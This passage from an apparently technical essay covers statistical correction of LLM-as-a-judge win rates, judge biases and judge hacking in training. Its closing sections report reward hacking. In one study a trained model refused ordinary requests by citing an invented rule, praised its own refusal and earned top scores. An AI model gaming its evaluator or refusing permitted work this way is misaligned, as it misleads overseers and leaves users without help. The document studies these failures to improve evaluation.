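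The same errors can also hide a gain, because each point of true improvement adds only s + t − 1 = 0.6 points to the observed rate. A model that truly wins 80% of comparisons therefore shows 73%. With these values, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 62.5% and too low when it is above. If the judge's errors were symmetric (s = t), a true 50% would still show as 50%, and all other win rates would shift toward 50%. If the judge guesses at random, s + t − 1 = 0 and its verdicts contain no information about the true win rate.

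### What human labels add to the interval

Estimating s and t requires a set of answer pairs that both people and the judge have compared. Suppose people label 200 pairs and prefer the aligned model's answer in 117 of them. The judge agrees on 99 of those 117, so s is about 0.85. People prefer the base model's answer in the other 83 pairs, and the judge agrees on 62 of them, so t is about 0.75. The judge must use the same prompt, settings and rule for combining the two answer orders as in the main evaluation, because s and t describe the whole procedure.

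The corrected rate is less certain than the observed one for two reasons. Dividing by s + t − 1 magnifies the original sampling error, and s and t are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, writing θ for the corrected rate and p for the observed rate over n prompts, is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

where m₁ is the number of labeled wins and m₀ the number of labeled losses. With an observed 60% on 500 other prompts, the raw half-width is 4.3 points. Knowing s and t exactly would make it 7.2 after the correction, and estimating them from 200 labels makes it 11.5. The corrected result of 58.3% no longer rules out a model that is worse than its base.

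That is wider than the interval from the 200 human labels alone, which has a half-width of 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a symmetric judge and a win rate near 50%, the correction beats the labels alone only if s and t both exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval. Judges often agree with human preferences far less than 85% of the time. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human labels in a dataset with 5,360 comparisons involving GPT-4 Turbo.

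Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It never estimates s and t. It takes the judge's win rate on the 500 unlabeled prompts and subtracts the judge's average error on the 200 labeled ones. Here the judge gives 60% on the labeled prompts and people give 58.5%, so the estimate is 60 − 1.5 = 58.5%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on labeled prompts + λ × (judge's rate on unlabeled prompts − judge's rate on labeled prompts)

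The term in brackets shows whether the 200 labeled prompts happened to favor the aligned model more than the other prompts did. With λ = 1 the estimator is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, which we can estimate from the labeled data.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction by s and t. Their formulas give the following half-widths for the example:

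| Method | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Correction by s and t | 11.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 7.4 points |
| Human labels only | 6.8 points |
| PPI++, best weight (λ = 0.43) | 5.9 points |

With the best weight, 500 judge verdicts narrow the interval about as much as 70 more human labels would. Even unlimited judge verdicts would narrow it only to 5.4 points, so once there are enough verdicts, the number of human labels limits the precision. If the judge is poor, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of weight when ranking many models. Prediction-powered inference also handles ties easily because it only averages scores, whereas the correction based on s and t needs a larger table of error rates.

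A drawback of prediction-powered estimates is that the labeled prompts must be a random sample of the same evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that these estimates become biased if the share of true wins differs between the labeled set and the rest, while the correction by s and t does not, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. If those rates also hold for later models, evaluators can measure s and t once and reuse them, which saves a lot of labeling.

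### Error rates depend on the models

Reusing s and t assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates whichever model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. The judge marked each answer right or wrong, so here s is the probability that it recognizes a right answer, and t is the probability that it recognizes a wrong one.

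On biology questions Gemma was truly more accurate, by 4.8 points. But for one judge, Mistral Large, s + t − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. The estimates of Gemma's lead came out as follows:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared s and t | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
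| Correction with separate s and t | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error much larger while still giving a confident interval. Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to use. Only PPI++ ranked the right model first, and its interval still missed the true value.

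Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a correction. On biology, this check would have clearly signalled a problem. On mathematics, it looked fairly reassuring because the intervals for the difference included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

The values of s and t are specific to a pair of models, and they change when either model does. Training against a judge is especially likely to change them, because it rewards answers that the judge overrates. Suppose an evaluator measured s = 0.85 and t = 0.75 on an early checkpoint, and further training taught the model to win more comparisons it should lose, so that t fell to 0.60. If the new checkpoint's true win rate against the base model is 50%, its measured win rate is 62.5%. Correcting with the old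 values still gives 62.5%, which now appears to account for the judge's mistakes, while correcting with the new values gives 50%.

Humans therefore have to label answers from the models under test, with a new set of labels for each checkpoint that matters. A small check on whether the old values still hold is a weak substitute, because with 100 true losses from each checkpoint it would miss a fall in t from 0.75 to 0.60 more than a third of the time. Since new labels are necessary, it makes sense to label answers to a random sample of the evaluation's prompts and use PPI++.

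## Preferences of the judge that repetition does not remove

Model judges have many stable biases besides a preference for long answers. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, identified 12 biases. Researchers usually test for a bias by adding or changing one feature, keeping the content of the answers the same, and counting how many verdicts change.

### Position

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version distilled from R1. They also tested GPT-4o. The models judged pairs of answers from four preference datasets, with one answer in each pair labeled as better, and four sets of factual questions (mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology) with ten options each. All judges ran at temperature 0.7, and the results are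 averages of three runs.

Wang and colleagues tested for position bias by placing the better answer first in one condition and second in the other. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent.

| Preference dataset | R1, better answer first | R1, better answer second | V3, better answer first | V3, better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 60 | 85 | 39 | 93 |
| Orca-DPO | 71 | 82 | 59 | 91 |
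| Py-DPO | 76 | 79 | 61 | 93 |
| Truthy-DPO | 73 | 78 | 59 | 79 |

A judge that ignored position would be equally accurate whether the better answer came first or second. R1 was 11 points more accurate on average when the better answer came second, so it picked the second answer in about 55% of comparisons. V3 had a gap of over 34 points and picked the second answer in about 67%.

On factual questions, the position of the correct option hardly affected R1. In chemistry, R1 scored 92% when the correct option came first and 91% when it came last, while V3 fell from 57% to 37%. V3 therefore favored early options on these questions, although it had favored the later answer on preference data.

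Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models prefer later answers because their training examples put the conclusion after long deliberation, so the models treat whatever comes last as more carefully considered. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek judges then chose the second answer more often. Wang and colleagues call this superficial reflection bias. But training to reason can't be the whole explanation, since V3 doesn't write long chains of thought and had a much larger position bias than R1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share some training data.

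*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, tested 17 models. Short phrases of this kind lowered accuracy by 10% to 15% on the most vulnerable preference data and by 2% to 9% on factual questions. The accuracy of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 79% to 65% on preference data. But the wrong answer always came second in this test, so the phrase may have drawn the judges toward the second answer or simply confused them. Repeating the test with the correct answer second would distinguish the two.

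An aligned model that has learned to reason may leave phrases from its reasoning in its visible answers, so it makes sense to remove the chain of thought from both models' outputs before judging.

Showing each pair in both orders is still the best remedy for position bias. Wang and colleagues also tried a warning in the prompt, five worked examples and a request to reflect on possible bias, but none reliably reduced it. Newer judges still have this bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 500 pairs from Chatbot Arena, which changed the verdict for 13% of pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, 16% with Gemma 4 26B and 20% with gpt-oss-120b.

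### Majority opinion and cited authority

To test for majority bias, Wang and colleagues added a false statement that most people favored the wrong answer. To test for authority bias, they supported the wrong answer with an invented expert or source. The table shows the change in each judge's accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

| Judge | Majority, preference data | Majority, factual data | Authority, preference data | Authority, factual data |
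|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| Llama 70B distilled from R1 | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |

R1's worst result was on Emerton-DPO, where the false majority claim lowered its accuracy from 73% to 37%, which is below chance. Wang and colleagues read its chains of thought and found that R1 usually began with an independent assessment, noted the conflict with the majority, and gradually changed the criteria until the majority's answer looked better. The final reasoning still read like an independent judgment, so checking only whether it supported the verdict would probably miss the problem.

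Appeals to authority showed the opposite pattern, with R1 resisting a fake expert on preference data but losing 11 points of accuracy on factual questions. In one chemistry example, R1 reached the correct answer in its chain of thought, then abandoned it for a false claim with a citation. Wang and colleagues suggest that R1 defers to authority when it isn't confident about a technical question. On Emerton-DPO, a preference dataset, its accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, perhaps because the citation prompted it to check the claim more carefully.

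The smaller changes in the table may well be noise. R1's accuracy on the unmodified chemistry questions was 76% in the majority experiment, 91% in the authority experiment and 95% in a third experiment, although nothing should have differed at that stage. In the majority experiment, each of the two reasoning models has identical published figures for history and psychology, so one set may be a copying error.

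That third experiment added irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that "Answer A" will go hiking this weekend. On Emerton-DPO, R1's accuracy fell from 68% to 56% when the sentence was about the better answer, and rose to 82% when it was about the worse one. On factual questions, its accuracy changed by at most 4 points.

A judge may be swayed by expert citations or by majority opinion. The aligned model can cite experts in its answers, but a win-rate evaluation doesn't normally tell the judge what most people think. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of citations with questions about common misconceptions, adding invented studies and academic jargon to the wrong answers and leaving the correct ones plain. With default reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 29% and Gemma 49%. An evaluator can limit the problem by verifying citations, or by telling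 the judge to give no credit for a source it can't check.

### Why studies of reasoning judges disagree

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning made their small Qwen3 judges more consistent for every kind of bias they tested. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions suggest. R1 lost less accuracy than V3 after a false majority claim, and the distilled Llama lost less than the ordinary Llama. GPT-4o, which did not use a long chain of thought, did better than all four, but its training also differed, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

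The mix of tasks explains part of the difference. When Jayarao and colleagues told the judge that 90% of people preferred one assistant, reasoning raised its consistency from 84% to 96% in RewardBench's Reasoning category, but only from 92% to 93% in ordinary chat. R1 also resisted majority opinion well on factual questions and poorly on preference data. When an answer can be checked, a chain of thought gives the judge some evidence to weigh against the majority's opinion, but that opinion looks like relevant evidence when the question is which of two acceptable answers people would like more.

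The tests also differed in which answer the majority claim favored. Wang and colleagues always attached the claim to the wrong answer, so every verdict that agreed with it was wrong. In the Qwen3 test, the claim could apparently favor either assistant, and a judge that already preferred the favored answer had no reason to change its verdict.

Both of Wang's studies report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change, but at temperature 0.7 some verdicts would have changed anyway through random variation. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts when given the same prompt twice, its robustness rate will be about 90% even if the added phrase has no effect. Changes in accuracy are more informative, because random flips alone should not lower average accuracy when the sampling settings stay the same.

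Finally, R1 and V3 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. Reasoning probably reduces these biases where the judge can verify the answer, but the evidence is much less reassuring for R1 on open-ended chat, which most win rates measure.

### Length control

Asking a model for more or less detail can change its win rate by 40 points, as the AlpacaEval experiments showed earlier. In the test by Jayarao and colleagues, padding had the strongest effect in the Chat Hard category, where the judge kept its verdict 59% of the time without reasoning and 72% with it.

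Length control estimates the win rate that the judge would have given if both answers had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. It is applied to the sum of three terms:

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the evaluated model's general advantage over its opponent.
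- The length term depends on d, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the opponent's. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning.
- In the instruction term, γₓ represents how difficult prompt x is for the opponent, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. This term mainly makes the other estimates more precise.

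After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero, predicts the probability of a win for each prompt, and averages the probabilities.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. If the aligned model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the base model's, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.46), or 66%. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to logistic(0.2), or 55%. The aligned model still wins more often than it loses, but most of its lead was associated with length.

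The adjusted figure can be interpreted like an ordinary win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 55% into 45%. However, the figure is a regression prediction, so it can't be calculated by counting verdicts.

Length control narrowed that 40-point range for GPT-4 Turbo to about 10 points (41.9% to 51.6%). It also raised the win rate of an older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved the model up 20 places on the leaderboard.

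A developer can still exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The correction therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

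The main objection to length control is that longer answers are sometimes better because of what they add. If training taught the model to include a missing step in a proof or a necessary warning about a medicine, its answers would be longer and better. The regression can't separate this useful length from padding, so setting the length term to zero removes part of the improvement. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes we want to compare models as if their answers had the same length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the appropriate length is undefined for many requests. It also reports that changing the requested length moved a model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so the control leaves some room for manipulation.

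Comparing an aligned model with its base is also difficult if the aligned model's answers are much longer on almost every prompt. The length term is then nearly the same everywhere, and the regression can't separate it from the model's general advantage. Because φ is penalized, much of the length effect goes into the model term, and the adjusted win rate stays too high. An evaluator can check for this by looking at the prompts where the two answers are about equally long. If there are hardly any, the adjusted win rate is mostly extrapolation. A laboratory with only two models also can't estimate the instruction term γₓ in the usual way, because it comes from the results of many models on the leaderboard. The simplest solution is to leave that term out.

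I would not replace the raw win rate with the adjusted one.

 Reporting both, along with the average length of each model's answers, lets readers see how much of the gain depends on length.

### Formatting and style

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of formatting on judges with mathematics problems. They gave the wrong answers typeset equations, step headings and labels, and left the correct answers in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the wrong answer in 2% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 5% and Gemma in 9%. The published results don't include the same answers without the formatting, so some of these may be ordinary mistakes. A reasoning judge can also solve these problems itself, so formatting could have more influence on its judgment of a travel blog post.

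Style control extends the length regression to other biases, which Dubois and colleagues point out can be added as features. For formatting, these could be the differences between the two responses in the number of headings, list items and bold phrases. The evaluator fits the regression with all of these features, then sets the length term and every style term to zero. Arena-Hard's adjustment for length and formatting has the same purpose.

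The objection to length control also applies to style control, since a numbered list is often the best way to present a recipe. Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to count. The effect of others, such as a confident tone or a familiar turn of phrase, stays in the model term and looks like quality.

### Answers from the judge or its relatives

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. A fair test compares the judge's verdicts with a gold standard for how often those answers deserve to win. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applied this test to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, after removing the chains of thought from the answers. The model's answers had a win rate of 49.0% under the gold judgments and 53.8% under the model's own. The study also found that self-preference was not necessarily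 weaker in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

The size and even the direction of this bias vary by judge. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference from −38% to +90% relative to other judges, so some models underrated their own answers. In a small comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own.

R1 doesn't usually judge its own answers in a win-rate evaluation, but it may judge a model that learned from them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a judge's bias toward "student" models trained on data from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned copies of two small pre-trained models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

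The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher. For each student, it calculates how far the own teacher's win rate is above the average of the two, as a percentage of that average. It then averages the results for both students. If a student's two win rates average 50%, a result of 24% for that student means that its own teacher gives it 62% and the other teacher gives it 38%.

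With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect doesn't appear with every pair of judges. Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students showed how much the relationship and the training method matter:

| Condition | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
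| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between answers, for preference training | 5.2% |

By analogy, R1 might strongly favor an aligned model fine-tuned on answers that R1 wrote, and favor it less if R1 only supplied the preferences. Li and colleagues did not test R1, so the size of these effects could differ. As with length bias, some of this bias should cancel out if the base model was also trained on R1's outputs.

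Much of the bias appears to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style but kept their meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralizing the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time. Asking R1 whether it recognizes an answer is therefore a poor test for leakage.

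Prompting didn't solve the problem either. On comparisons with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its outputs 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored their opponents. A warning in the prompt did not reduce the gap, which was 18.3 points, and asking for a chain of thought reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the one that produced the training data or preferences. This requires knowing where the data came from, but public datasets often mix answers from several models. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of data from the judge, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

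### Asking judges to correct themselves

Yin and colleagues tested two ways for a judge to reduce its own bias without further training. In bias-aware prompting, the prompt warns the judge about a specific bias before it compares the answers. In self-debiasing, the judge reaches a verdict, then checks it for the bias and decides again. The table shows results averaged over the three judges. The position row shows how often the verdict stayed the same after the answers swapped places, and the other rows show accuracy. All values are percentages.

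| Bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning first | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Majority opinion | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Positive tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Cited authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The largest gain was Gemma's accuracy on length, which rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. Warning the judge first was less dependable. It improved 13 combinations and worsened 7, and on formatting it made all three judges slightly worse.

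The warning worked best against false authority. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of these comparisons wrong. The warning corrected 62, and self-debiasing only 28. In a typical failure, the judge wrote in its critique that the citation was invented but still called the original verdict unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question.

A request that named length bias raised Claude's accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6%, while a general request to look for any systematic bias raised it to only 94.8%. For position bias, the general request worked as well as the specific one.

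These results may overstate how useful the methods are for a real win rate. In every test except position, the answer with the suspicious feature was wrong. A judge that penalized citations or neat formatting would have done very well, but it would also reject good answers that had them. The questions also had factual answers, and earlier results on preference data were mixed. The follow-up study of fake reasoning found that asking reasoning models to reflect sometimes lowered their accuracy on preference data by 8%. But when Wang and colleagues tried to reduce majority bias on Truthy-DPO, R1's accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with a request to reflect, 68% with a specific warning and 75% with five worked examples.

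Evaluators with human labels can correct several biases at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's stated confidence after the comparison. If the judge is 70% confident in an answer, people should prefer that answer about 70% of the time, including when that answer is longer, appears first or comes from the judge's own family. The method uses numerical representations of the two answers to find groups of comparisons where the judge's confidence doesn't match people's preferences, then adjusts the confidence there. Evaluators therefore don't have to list every bias in advance.

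Across five datasets, the method reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best alternatives, which included length control and swapping the order of the answers, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The gains were largest on datasets with tens of thousands of labels, and on one of the small datasets two simpler methods corrected position bias better.

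Calibration brings the judge's preferences closer to those of the people who supplied the labels, so if they favored long answers, the corrected judge will too. Length control instead removes any advantage associated with length, even if people prefer the longer answers.

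## How a trained model comes to exploit its judge

Judge hacking is reward hacking in which the reward comes from a judge. It happens because training on the judge's rewards makes answers that the judge scores highly more common, including bad answers that it overrates.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

The mechanism is easiest to see with a judge that accepts or rejects single answers to questions with known solutions. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, splits the judge's pass rate, the share of all answers that it accepts, into two parts:

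pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Rewarding a model when the judge accepts its answer can raise the pass rate by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more likely to be accepted, and both earn the same reward. If the base model sometimes solves a question, training reinforces its right answers along with any wrong ones the judge accepts. If it never solves the question, every rewarded answer is wrong. If the judge accepts 40% of those wrong answers at first, training pushes that share toward 100%, and the pass rate more than doubles although the model still can't solve the question.

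The model doesn't need to know that a judge exists, because reinforcement learning simply makes the better-rewarded of its sampled answers more likely.

A weakness in the judge matters only if the model's answers sometimes trigger it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a control run in which the model gave only 5 exploitable answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned the exploit. With a judge built to accept every answer that lacked a box around the final result, exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Exploitation can therefore start late and suddenly, and a short training run may end before it appears. The paper's main aim is to predict which weaknesses a model will learn to exploit, which the next section covers along with other checks.

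### Measuring the damage with a gold standard

Researchers can't detect judge hacking from the judge's scores alone, so they need a second measure to treat as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) introduced the design that most later studies follow. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

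The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the gold score when the proxy picks the best of n answers:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly exploitation lowers it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and then falls.

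Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the training, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as a smaller model's.

Noise explains part of this pattern. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus a random error, the answers it scores highest will tend to be ones whose scores the error raised. When the errors vary as much as the gold scores, and both follow a normal distribution, only half of any rise in the proxy's score reflects a rise in the gold score. But with random error alone, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly. Since it fell, optimization must also have led to answers that the proxy systematically overrated.

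Many training recipes penalize KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far training can safely go and found that, with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard, the gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

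These reward models score one answer at a time and write no reasoning. In both studies the gold standard is also a model, so the studies can't detect errors that the gold standard shares with the proxy.

### Three routes into a win rate

A model learns to exploit its judge most directly when developers use the same judge for training and for the final comparison, since every exploit it learns then counts as an improvement. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward hacking DeepSeek saw with its helpfulness rewards can also lower performance on complex reasoning tasks.

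A held-out judge, one not used in training, helps only if it rejects the answers that fooled the training judge. Two judges can share a weakness because they learned from similar data, or because some bad answers are hard for any model to recognize.

A developer can also inflate a win rate without training on any judge, by testing many checkpoints and reporting the best result.

### The best of 20 checkpoints

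Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints that are all equally good, each with a true win rate of 55% against the base model. With one verdict on each of 500 prompts and no ties, each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning checkpoint will therefore show about 59%, which is 4.1 points better than it really is. The overstatement grows with the number of checkpoints:

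| Equally good checkpoints tested | Expected overstatement of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that also covers candidates of different quality. For a fresh set of prompts, it is

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

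where σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (1.87 for 20), and h² is the share of the variance in the results that comes from real differences. If the checkpoints' true win rates also had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, h² would be one half and σ would be 3.1. The winner would look 5.8 points better than the average checkpoint and would really be 2.9 points better. Choosing the best checkpoint is then worthwhile, but half of its apparent lead is luck.

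The calculation assumes independent errors, but checkpoints from one run usually answer the same prompts, and prompts that happen to suit one checkpoint will probably suit the others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for 20 equally good checkpoints falls from 4.1 points to 2.9.

Keeping every change that appears to help has a similar effect. Suppose a change to the training makes the model 2.2 points worse, and the test has a standard error of 2.2 points. The change will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average 1.2 points, which is 3.4 points too high.

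*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found, as expected, that reporting the winning configuration's own score consistently overstated performance in experiments with 11 open models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that the same effect also makes models near the bottom of leaderboards look worse than they are.

Testing the winner on new prompts removes the luck but not the judge's bias, because a checkpoint that won by writing longer answers will win again if the same judge compares them. Zhou showed that selection alone can inflate a judge's scores. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the share the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden unit tests. When the judge picked its favorite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only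 from 27% to 29%.

### Reasoning judges and deceptive answers

A judge that reasons might be harder to exploit, because it can examine an answer before scoring it. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using a version of the proxy-and-gold design. Their gold standard was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort. It scored about 164,000 answers one at a time, from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores.

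Some of these training judges output only a score. To make the reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues distilled gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought into the Qwen3 models, then improved those models through reinforcement learning. They used each judge to train three models that already followed instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models on 1,000 held-out prompts.

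Most models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty did not prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The usual interpretation of this design would be that reasoning had solved the problem.

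Liu and colleagues then checked more than 100 answers by hand, and all followed the same pattern. The Llama model refused an ordinary request, such as one for a short essay, by citing a rule it had invented to fit the request, and then praised its own refusal. In one printed judgment, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule as genuine, found no adversarial content, and gave the top mark to an answer that would have been useless to a user.

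The type of training judge mattered far more than its agreement with the gold standard. The table gives each judge's agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Gold scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Collapsed |
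| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose very high |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Same hacking as without reasoning |
| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high effort |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the distilled 4B judge did, but training against the two had opposite results. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will resist exploitation by a model trained against it.

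Distillation and long reasoning were both necessary for the high gold scores. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable, but shared weaknesses could also explain the result. A judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably acquired its weaknesses too, so answers that exploited the distilled judge also scored well with gpt-oss-120b. Judges that weren't trained on its reasoning had different weaknesses, and answers that exploited those did not score well with gpt-oss-120b.

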